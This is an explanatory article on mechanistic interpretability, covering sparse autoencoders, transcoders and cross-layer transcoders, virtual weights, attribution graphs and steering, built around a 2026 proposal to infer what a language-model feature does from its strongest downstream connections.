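# Using a feature's downstream connections to infer its circuit and its effect on behaviour

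## What features are and how they are usually described

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. In language models, the parts that researchers now work with most are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs and often has a meaning that a person can recognise, such as a topic or a word that is about to come next. A feature affects the output partly through its downstream connections, which are its links to features in later layers that take its signal as input. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner proposed using the strongest of these connections to judge what a feature does. Anthropic, the AI company where they work, presents the results in that collection as preliminary, similar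 to what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then multiplies the final layer's vector for the last token by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

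Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can depend on the words before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

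Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out the indices that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use, one layer does this to the vector *x* at a given position:

*m* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x′* = *m* + MLP(*m*)

The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every block so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, a name that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every block reads from the stream and writes to it. A block reads a direction by taking the dot product of the stream with it, which measures how much of that direction the stream contains, and writes by adding a vector to the stream. What an early layer writes stays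 available to all later layers unless one of them writes the opposite.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers learn very little from knowing that such a neuron is active, even though neurons are the obvious units to study.

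One widely held explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so some directions must overlap if a model has more features than that. In a plane, for example, only two directions fit at right angles, but three features can be placed at 120 degrees to each other. If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives −0.5 instead of 0, and a ReLU removes the error. If the first and second features are both active with strength 1, the reading for the first is 0.5 instead of 1. The overlap is tolerable as long as features are sparse, because few are then active together and such interference is rare.

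Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this can happen when a network's features are at right angles to each other but their directions do not line up with the neurons. In either case, researchers have to look for directions, because examining individual neurons is not enough to find the features.

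### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Dictionary learning is the general name for methods that recover such directions from a model's activations. A common tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on vectors from one fixed place in the model. It converts each activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the same vector from the list:

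*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *f*₁ is how active the first feature is on this input, *d*₁ is its direction, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty keeps the list sparse. The list is usually much longer than the vector. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the size of the autoencoder. So a "feature" in this sense is partly a product of the autoencoder and its settings. Bricken and colleagues take no firm position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

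An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. A transcoder has the same architecture, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output vector from the block's input vector.

An invented example is a "storm" feature in layer 8 of a 20-layer model. Like every transcoder feature, it has an encoder vector, the direction it reads to set its activation, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes when active. To keep the numbers small, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and is (2, 1, 0) at the word "storm" when layer 8's MLP block reads it. If the encoder vector is (1, 1, 0), its dot product with the stream is 3. The feature stays at zero below a threshold, say 1, and 3 is above it, so the activation is 3. With a decoder vector of (0, 0, 0.5), the feature adds 3 × (0, 0, 0.5) = (0, 0, 1.5) to the stream. At the word "breakfast", the stream might be (0, 0.5, 1). The dot product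 is then 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature writes nothing.

The storm feature reads from one direction and writes to another. The definition doesn't require the two directions to be similar, and in the toy case they have no component in common.

This separation of reading from writing is also why transcoders suit the study of connections. Suppose that a researcher wants to know how an SAE feature before an MLP block affects an SAE feature after it. The signal has to pass through the block's neurons, of which a typical SAE feature involves a great many, each with its own nonlinearity. How strongly the earlier feature acts on the later one then depends on whatever else is in the input. A transcoder takes the place of those neurons, and its nonlinearity sits inside each feature, between the reading and the writing. Once the storm feature has written (0, 0, 1.5), that vector travels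 along the residual stream by addition alone until a later feature's encoder vector reads it. The strength of this direct link is a fixed number, a virtual weight, which is the same on every input. Dunefsky and colleagues give this input-invariance as their main reason for using transcoders at all. (Signals can also travel from one position to another through attention, and the strength of that route does vary with the text.)

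### The cross-layer kind

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work with a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. As a CLT feature, the storm feature would have one encoder vector and 13 decoder vectors, for layers 8 to 20. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer *n* draws on features from all layers up to *n*:

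*ŷ*(*n*) = *D*(1→*n*) *a*(1) + *D*(2→*n*) *a*(2) + … + *D*(*n*→*n*) *a*(*n*)

where *a*(1) is the list of feature activations in layer 1 and *D*(1→*n*) holds the decoder vectors with which those features write to layer *n*. Training again balances reconstruction error, now summed over all layers, against a sparsity penalty.

Models often amplify the same signal over many layers. Separate transcoders for each layer represent that signal as a chain of near-duplicate features, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it with one. However, the CLT may compute in one step what the model computes in several. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP blocks with their trained features and call the result a replacement model. They acknowledge that even a perfect reconstruction of the activations would not guarantee that the replacement model computes them by the same mechanism.

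### Top activating examples and top unembeds

A newly trained feature comes without a label. It is a set of vectors, and somebody has to work out what it stands for.

Researchers usually start with the feature's top activating examples. They run a large body of text through the model, compute the feature's activation at every token, and keep the snippets where it is highest. Ameisen and colleagues take their snippets from public text collections and chat transcripts and highlight each token by activation strength. They also show examples at lower strengths, down to zero, which is sensible because weak activations are often polysemantic even when the strong ones seem to share a single meaning. For the storm feature, the list might contain a coastal weather warning, a page from a sea novel and a news report on a hurricane. A person or another language model reads the snippets and writes a label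 such as "storms at sea". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

A feature's activation context is the kind of text in which it is active. Its activation depends on the encoder vector and on what the stream contains at that point, so top activating examples describe what the feature reads from the stream. Two features in the same layer with the same encoder vector and threshold would have identical examples even if their outputs differed.

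Researchers usually describe what a feature writes by listing its top unembeds, the output tokens that it raises most through its direct path to the output. To find them, they multiply the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers. In the toy example, suppose the unembedding direction is (0, 1, 2) for the token "thunder" and (1, 0, −1) for "sunny". Their dot products with the storm feature's decoder vector (0, 0, 0.5) are 1 and −0.5. At an activation of 3, the direct path therefore raises the logit of "thunder" by 3 and lowers that of "sunny" by 1.5. (Real models rescale the stream before the unembedding, which these figures ignore.) Sorting the results for the whole vocabulary puts the top unembeds at one end and the most suppressed tokens at the other. A CLT feature has many decoder vectors, and their sum is what reaches the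 output directly.

The calculation uses the logit lens, a technique for translating a model's internal vectors into output tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note, applies it in the same way to whole paths through a model, multiplying what a path adds to the residual stream by the unembedding.

Ameisen and colleagues remark that top unembeds tend to be more meaningful for features in later layers. The calculation covers only the direct path from a feature to the output. There is very little between a layer 19 feature and the output, whereas twelve more layers can respond to what the storm feature writes in layer 8. Labelling is generally easiest in the earliest and latest layers. Many early features are active on one specific token or a few related ones, and many late features promote a specific token, which researchers describe with labels like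 "say thunder". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

### Circuits, attribution graphs and steering

A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. In an early definition, the nodes were directions in activation space and the edges were the weights between them. Later authors have applied the word to almost any subgraph of a network's components, with edges defined by whatever measure of influence they chose. Work on connections between features uses the word in a sense closer to the early one.

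An attribution graph maps how the active features on one prompt influenced one another and the output. For example, a model would probably continue the prompt "The storm broke overhead with a clap of" with "thunder". The graph for this prompt has a node for each active feature at each token position, each prompt token and each of the most likely output tokens, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from one feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a storm feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.4, the edge is 1.2. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input, which must exceed a threshold for the feature to activate.

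The sums are exact because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream, fixed at their values on the prompt. As a result, the graph includes information that attention carried from "storm" to "of", but it doesn't show why attention linked those two words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

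Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs to see how the output changes. Raising the activation is called positive steering, and lowering it is called negative steering or inhibition.

Multiplicative steering multiplies the feature's activation by a factor. At the word "storm", a factor of 2 changes the storm feature's contribution from (0, 0, 1.5) to (0, 0, 3), a factor of 0 deletes it, and a factor of −1 reverses it to (0, 0, −1.5). Multiplication has no effect where the feature is inactive, because the activation is zero. Additive steering adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the stream whether or not the feature is active. Adding four units of the storm feature would add (0, 0, 2) to the stream even in a text unrelated to storms.

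An experimenter changing a CLT feature must also choose the layers at which to change it. The feature writes to many layers, and what it writes to one may already partly cause what the model computes in the next. Adding the feature's decoder vector at every layer can therefore count the same effect twice.

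## Why look at what a feature feeds into

Anthropic's May 2026 note begins with two features that look alike but behave differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and told it to answer in one word, and it answered "Green". Several CLT features that respond to the word "green" and to green-related text were active on this prompt, including the two that the note compares, Feature A and Feature B.

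The usual descriptions hardly distinguish Feature A from Feature B. Both have top activating examples from code about the colour green, and their top unembeds are all related to green. They sit in similar middle layers and are active on the same token of the prompt. However, inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A changed nothing. A researcher who knew only the similarities would probably have concluded that both features help to produce the answer.

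Their downstream features are very different. Goel and colleagues ranked them with TWERA, a score that weights the fixed strength of each connection by how the features it links are active together. Feature A's strongest connections lead to features for hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use to specify colours. One of these features predicts the next digits inside a code, and another responds to lines that set a colour, such as "success: #6dbe5b". Feature B connects to a wider range of features for naming colours, in several languages and in code. One of them promotes the word "green".

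If Feature A is about green as a hex code, inhibiting it should change the model's answer to some prompt. Goel and colleagues tried "What is the hex value of green?" The model normally answers 00FF00, where the three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue. When they inhibited Feature A, the model answered 0000FF, which is blue.

The hex result is better evidence than the grass result because the researchers used the list of downstream features to come up with a new prompt, and the prompt worked. With the grass result, they already knew which feature changed the answer, which makes it easy to find an explanation in the two lists. However, the text of the note gives no result for inhibiting Feature B on the hex prompt, so Feature B may matter on both prompts. The evidence also comes from a single pair of features, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

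### From a feature's readers to its effects

The reasoning behind the method has three steps:

1. A feature can affect the output only through the components that read what it writes, namely later features, attention and the unembedding.
2. Different components can read two features that are active on the same token.
3. So a feature's strongest immediate readers may stand in for the behaviours that it affects.

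The claim that a feature acts only through its readers follows almost entirely from the architecture. Suppose that a feature has activation *a* and decoder vector *d*, and a researcher deletes its contribution at the position where the model predicts the next token. The residual stream loses *a* × *d*. Nothing else changes until a later block computes a different output because of the loss. For an output token with unembedding direction *u*, and leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, the change in its logit is

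change in logit = −*a*(*u* · *d*) + *u* · (change in later attention outputs) + *u* · (change in later MLP outputs)

Top unembeds describe only the direct path, the term −*a*(*u* · *d*). The rest of the feature's effect passes through later blocks. If the feature is active at an earlier position than the one from which the model predicts, even the direct path needs attention to carry the vector forward to that position.

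A list of downstream features doesn't include everything that the feature affects. A transcoder reconstructs the MLP blocks imperfectly, so part of a block's response may belong to no feature. The list also misses the effect of rescaling the residual stream. Removing one vector changes the length of the whole stream, so the rescaling slightly changes the strength of every other signal, including those in unrelated directions.

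Attention is probably the largest gap, because attribution graphs leave out why attention links one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". "National" had very little influence on the output in their graph. They suspect it contributes mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, a feature for "National" could matter a good deal on this prompt even if no downstream feature shows it.

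An invented version of the green pair shows how a feature's effects depend on which later components read it. Suppose both features have activation 2 on the grass prompt, and Feature A writes along (1, 0, 1) while Feature B writes along (1, 1, 0). The unembedding direction for "green" is (1, 0, 0), so each feature directly raises the "green" logit by 2.

If we add a later "say green" feature that reads along (0, 1, 0) and has a threshold of 1, it receives 2 from Feature B and nothing from Feature A. Its activation is therefore 2, and its decoder vector of (3, 0, 0) raises the logit of "green" by 6, to 10. The logit of "red" is 5 throughout. Deleting Feature A lowers "green" to 8, so the model still answers "green". Deleting Feature B instead removes its direct contribution and switches off "say green", which lowers "green" to 2, and the model answers "red".

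Feature A also feeds into a "hex digits" feature, which reads along (0, 0, 1) and has a threshold of 3. On the grass prompt, the hex digits feature receives only 2 and stays inactive. On a prompt about hex codes, other features might supply another 2, which would make it active, and deleting Feature A would then switch it off. The connection is the same on both prompts, but it affects the output on only one.

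The architecture guarantees that a feature's readers matter, and the toy model shows that they can differ. Neither fact establishes that the few strongest immediate readers indicate what the feature does. That is an empirical hypothesis, and Goel and colleagues word it cautiously, writing that these readers "might serve as a proxy" for the behaviours a feature influences.

Inferring a feature's effect on behaviour from its strongest downstream connections works only if those few connections account for most of the effect. A feature could have thousands of weak connections that together outweigh its ten strongest. Its strong connections could also lead to features that push the output in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

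Inferring a feature's effect on the output from the features it directly feeds into is also riskier when the path to the output is long, because those features feed into others in turn. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from the prompt's tokens to the output of 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders in each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of length 7 that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. In such a path, the feature that a Copenhagen feature feeds into most strongly may well be another Copenhagen feature, which gives a researcher almost no new information.

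The CLT collapsed this chain into features in layer 1, so the next feature downstream should be more informative. But the CLT graph also leaves out an interaction that the original model may well rely on. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another.

The remaining difficulty is that a ranking computed over a large body of text describes what a feature usually connects to, while a steering experiment uses a single prompt, on which those downstream features may be below their activation thresholds. Only experiments can show whether downstream connections still help predict a feature's effect. Goel and colleagues tested this on ten groups of similar-looking features and found that using the connections modestly improved predictions of which feature would change the answer.

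### What activation-based descriptions leave out

The green pair doesn't seem to be an isolated case. Several larger studies suggest that the text that activates a feature is often not a good guide to the feature's effects.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of describing a feature. The first, which is the standard method, used the feature's top activating examples. The second used the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's projection onto the vocabulary, the calculation behind top unembeds. The third amplified the feature on 32 random snippets of text and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, then turned the evidence from each method into a short description. The study covered 9,600 autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B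 and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama.

They then tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the model's outputs. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's mean activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. They gave a judge model the description and all three sets of text, and it had to pick the set that matched, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

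Descriptions from activating examples did better on the input test, and the two output-based kinds did better on the output test, often by a wide margin of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined all three sources beat those from any single source on both tests, except that an optimised version of the activation-based method won the input test on the Llama neurons. So activating examples and output evidence each contain information the other lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact alone is enough to work out that the feature is about things like trade wars and bidding wars.

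These results need some care because the researchers call the output test fairly noisy. The test is also much easier than telling Feature A from Feature B, since the judge only has to separate a feature's effect from those of two random features. The vocabulary projection helped in this test but not at all with the green pair.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests, one from activating examples and one from the vocabulary projection. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In another 23%, the projection gave a more general concept than the examples did, and in a further 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The descriptions had no clear relation in the remaining 13%.

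Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a larger gap in the same model. They built a language-model agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes when amplified in the contexts that activate it. Of the 215 features for which both descriptions passed their checks, 70.7% had descriptions that differed in meaning. The two meanings were usually related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In 7% of cases they could not establish a connection, as with a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

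The exact share depends on how large a difference must be to count. Liu and colleagues sorted the features with help from a language model and reviewed its labels. Two specialists who independently labelled a sample of 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. Both studies also left out features that had no passing description, so neither percentage holds for features in general. Still, it seems that activating text usually indicates roughly what a feature does but often misses its specific effect, so it isn't enough for choosing between two green features.

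In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about whole autoencoders. They trained 90 of them on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new sequences would activate it. To score steering, they added features' decoder vectors to the stream and had a judge model rate whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

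Autoencoders with more interpretable features were somewhat better for steering (Kendall's tau rank correlation 0.298, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that in roughly 65% of pairs of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues then restricted each autoencoder to the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores roughly doubled or more, and their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop is a little hard to interpret because they also kept whichever subset of features steered best for each autoencoder, which could have evened out differences between them. The comparison is also between autoencoders, so it gives no direct evidence on whether the easier-to-describe features within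 a single autoencoder are the ones that steer. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a high interpretability score, which measures only how well somebody can predict a feature's activation, is a sign that the feature will be useful for control.

### Direct and indirect influence on the output

None of these studies measures how much of a feature's effect runs through other features. Ameisen and colleagues come closer with an ablation test. They deleted each feature in the attribution graphs of 20 prompts and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after each deletion. The KL divergence is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the whole vocabulary, where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* is its new one. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the new probabilities differ more from the original ones.

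They wanted to know which of three numbers, all available before the deletion, best predicts the size of the change. The candidates were the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output in the attribution graph, and its influence, which also counts every route through other features.

To compute influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a feature's influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output. If the matrix *N* holds the rescaled edges, the calculation is

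influence = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + …

where *N* covers paths of one step, *N*² paths of two steps, and so on. When the graph includes several possible output tokens, each counts in proportion to its probability.

In the invented green example, the logit of "green" receives 2 from Feature A, 2 from Feature B and 6 from "say green". Dividing by the total of 10 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. All of the input to "say green" comes from Feature B, so Feature B's influence is 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8, while Feature A's is 0.2. Deleting Feature A lowers the logit by 2, and deleting Feature B lowers it by 8. The influence scores match these effects, even though the two features have equal direct edges to "green".

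On the real prompts, influence predicted the effect of a deletion best, followed by the direct edge and then activation. Activation's weak result fits the green pair, in which both features were active but only one mattered. The gap between influence and the direct edge indicates that downstream routes through other features carry information about a feature's effect that the direct path lacks.

This supports looking downstream in general, but only indirectly supports using a short list of the strongest direct downstream connections. Influence covers paths of any length on one prompt, whereas the list covers single steps and averages over many texts. The test also measures only how much the output changed, not how it changed. A feature that promotes "green" and one that suppresses it could have the same influence and produce the same KL divergence when deleted.

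A feature's top unembeds leave out every route through later features, so for a middle-layer feature they may describe only a small part of its effect. The list of tokens doesn't show how small, because it ranks tokens by score but omits the scores. A feature that raises the score of "green" by 0.01 and one that raises it by 5 can have the same top unembeds.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that descriptions from the vocabulary projection do worse on the output test in early layers and improve gradually with depth. Liu and colleagues also found a problem in shallow layers, where the projected tokens often just resemble the tokens that activate the feature. They report that in the middle layers, neither the activating text nor the projection alone reliably describes the feature's effect.

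Green-related top unembeds are therefore weak evidence that a middle-layer feature makes the model answer "green". They are much better evidence when the feature is a late one, like "say green". If a late feature like this is among those that a middle-layer feature feeds into most strongly, a researcher can also use the late feature's top unembeds to learn about the earlier one, provided the connection is active on the prompt being studied.

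## Computing the connections between features

Before researchers can list a feature's strongest downstream connections, they need a number for the strength of each one. In this calculation, the earlier feature is the source and the later one is the target. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a source can influence a target:

- **Residual-direct:** the source writes to the residual stream, and the target's encoder vector reads what it wrote at the same token position.
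- **Attention-direct:** one or more attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, pick up what the source wrote and carry it to the position where the target reads it.
- **Indirect:** the source changes the activations of other features, and the target reads what those features write.

A virtual weight covers only the residual-direct route. An edge in an attribution graph combines the residual-direct and attention-direct routes. The indirect route appears as a path of several edges.

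### The virtual weight

The formula is simplest for transcoders trained separately on each layer. Each source then has a single decoder vector *d*. If the source has activation *a* and the target's encoder vector is *e*, Dunefsky and colleagues give the source's contribution to the target at a token as

contribution = *a* × (*d* · *e*)

The dot product *d* · *e* is the virtual weight. The formula works because the residual stream is a sum, and the dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. The target's input is the dot product of its encoder vector with the whole stream, so each earlier feature makes its own contribution to that input, whatever else is in the stream. The derivation assumes that the transcoders closely approximate the MLP blocks they replace.

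A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer that it writes to, so its virtual weight adds up several of them. For a source in layer *s* and a target in layer *t*, it is

*V* = (*d*(*s*) + *d*(*s*+1) + … + *d*(*t*−1)) · *e*

where *d*(*s*) is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer *s*. The sum stops one layer before the target's because the target reads the stream before the MLP block in its own layer has added anything.

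For example, suppose that a source in layer 8 writes (0.6, 0.2, 0) to layer 8 and (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) to layer 9. A target in layer 10 reads the sum of the two, (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). If the target's encoder vector is (1, 0.5, −1), the virtual weight is

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.0

A second target in layer 10 has the encoder vector (0, −1, 2), which gives a weight of −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. When the source has an activation of 3, it adds 3.0 to the first target's input and subtracts 1.2 from the second's. Each target becomes active only if its total input is above its threshold.

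The weight also depends on the target's layer. A target in layer 9 with the encoder vector (1, 0.5, −1) would read only (0.6, 0.2, 0), so its weight would be 0.7.

Once the transcoder is trained, computing these connections doesn't require running the model on any text. A researcher can find all of one source's connections by multiplying its summed decoder vectors by the encoder vectors in each later layer. Doing this for every source takes far more computation. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer research model has 10 million features spread over 17 layers, which gives roughly 47 trillion pairs. Many of the large weights have no effect on the model's behaviour because the two features are never active together, so ranking connections by raw virtual weight can be misleading.

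The size of a single virtual weight can also be misleading because a feature's scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling a target feature's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vectors would double every virtual weight leading into it without changing what it writes.

The second is that models rescale the stream before each block. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders that read the rescaled stream, so they multiply each connection by a constant, which they estimate from the length of the stream vector before and after rescaling. This constant is the same for every source that a target reads at a given position, so it doesn't affect which source contributes most. But it can change how a single source's targets rank when they are in different layers.

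### Recognising a feature from its weights

Dunefsky and colleagues examined whether a person can interpret weights computed without any text, using nine blind case studies in GPT-2 small. They picked random features and tried to work out what activated them. They could use activations and connections, but they couldn't read the activating text and knew the prompts and tokens only by number.

One of these features was in the ninth of the model's 12 layers. On a prompt that activated it strongly, the largest contributions came from first-layer features at several positions. To see which tokens would activate each of these first-layer features most, the researchers multiplied its encoder vector by the model's starting vector for every token in the vocabulary. They found features for semicolons, an opening bracket and years such as 1973 and 1971.

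Another contribution came from a feature in the seventh layer, which they interpreted using its virtual weights. Two of its strongest connections came from first-layer features, one for Eastern European surname endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and one for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. They concluded that the seventh-layer feature was about surnames, and that the original feature activated on semicolons inside citations, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The top activating examples confirmed this.

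This result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and concerns a feature's upstream connections. The formula is the same in both directions, but upstream connections are probably easier to interpret because they lead back to first-layer features, which often respond to a single token. The downstream connections of a middle-layer feature may lead to other middle-layer features that are just as hard to label.

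### What the virtual weight leaves out

An attention head takes the stream at each earlier position, multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W*, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. It weights each earlier position by an attention score that depends on the text. The contribution of a source through one head is therefore

contribution = *a* × attention score × (*Wd* · *e*)

where *d* is what the source has written by the time the head reads the stream. The last factor, *Wd* · *e*, is fixed, so it is a kind of virtual weight for that head.

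In the example above, suppose that a head in layer 9 copies the first dimension of the stream into the third and discards the rest. Before that layer, the source has written only (0.6, 0.2, 0), which the head turns into (0, 0, 0.6). For the target with encoder vector (0, −1, 2), the weight through this head is 1.2. If the source's activation is 3 and the attention score from a later token to the source's position is 0.5, the source adds 3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 to the target's input at the later token. The residual-direct weight between the same two features was −0.4, so the source inhibits the target at its own position and excites it at the later one.

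Attention can also carry the main part of a computation. In the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues studied, features active on the word "Digital" feed into features that promote a D in the right place. The D-promoting features are active at the end of the prompt, several tokens later, so attention heads have to carry the signal there. A list based on residual-direct weights could easily omit this connection.

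Researchers can compute the fixed weights for a head if they know which head matters. Dunefsky and colleagues did so for prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 37. They traced the computation on one prompt and found that a head in layer 9 carried information about the first year to features in layer 10. They then computed the fixed weights from first-layer features through this head to the layer 10 features that varied most across 100 such prompts. The strongest connections came from features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is unlikely a coincidence, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

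If researchers don't know which attention head carries the signal between two features, they would need a separate set of weights for every head, and more for signals that pass through several heads in turn. Even then, the weights would not show when each head attends to the source feature's position.

The indirect route doesn't have a fixed strength. Each feature along the way has a threshold, so whether it passes the signal on depends on what the other features contribute on that text. Researchers can trace the route one step at a time by looking up the downstream features of each downstream feature, but every extra step assumes that the feature in between is active.

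### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

With per-layer transcoders, a feature's strongest downstream connections often lead to copies of itself, as in the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such chains form because the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including their own research model. The model rescales the stream before reading it, so anything an early layer wrote becomes relatively weaker unless later layers write it again.

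The copies also make it easier to lose track of a circuit, because a single missing feature interrupts the path. Ameisen and colleagues measured the share of influence on the output that their graphs could trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For one example prompt, the share was 0.61 with a CLT of 10 million features and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. On a more lenient measure, which counts partial explanations, the two graphs were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. If this prompt is typical, most of the CLT's advantage is in keeping long paths intact, which matters less for a list of immediate downstream features than for a full graph.

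The drawback of CLTs is that their training favours short chains whether or not the model uses them. The sparsity penalty for each active feature can't exceed a fixed maximum, so one feature that writes to seven layers incurs a smaller penalty than seven features that each write to one. Even if the model computes something in seven steps, training pushes the CLT to represent it as one.

It's unclear how much this matters in practice. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature in both the original model and the replacement model and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders scored about the same, so on this evidence they aren't clearly more faithful. However, this test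 measures the overall response, so the CLT could still have skipped steps in a particular circuit.

CLTs also have many more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters, so about nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take around 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features on the 9B model would take around 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to perform equally well.

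A researcher who only has per-layer transcoders can still use downstream connections, but has to follow them past near-copies of the feature until the labels change. This takes more work and relies on more of the features in between being active.

### Other ways of linking features

Virtual weights require transcoders for the relevant layers, but many models have only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) links SAE features by comparing their decoder vectors. For a feature in the residual stream after a given layer, the method finds the most similar decoder vector in each of three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If the best match is in the earlier stream and the other two are poor, the feature probably just passed through the layer.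 If the only good match is in the MLP output, the MLP block probably created it. Repeating this layer by layer produces a graph that the paper calls a flow graph.

This method is very cheap. It uses existing SAEs and needs no text, although the decoder vectors have to be in the same space. (The public attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B are not, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own.)

But decoder similarity finds features that write the same thing as the source, whereas a virtual weight finds features that read what the source writes. Suppose the target with encoder vector (1, 0.5, −1) has the decoder vector (0, 0, 1). Its virtual weight from the source is 1.0, the stronger of the two in the example, but the cosine similarity between the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's decoder vector is only about 0.1. Similarity is therefore good for following one concept through the layers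 but poor for finding where that concept triggers a different one. For the two green features, it would probably have found more green features and missed the hex codes.

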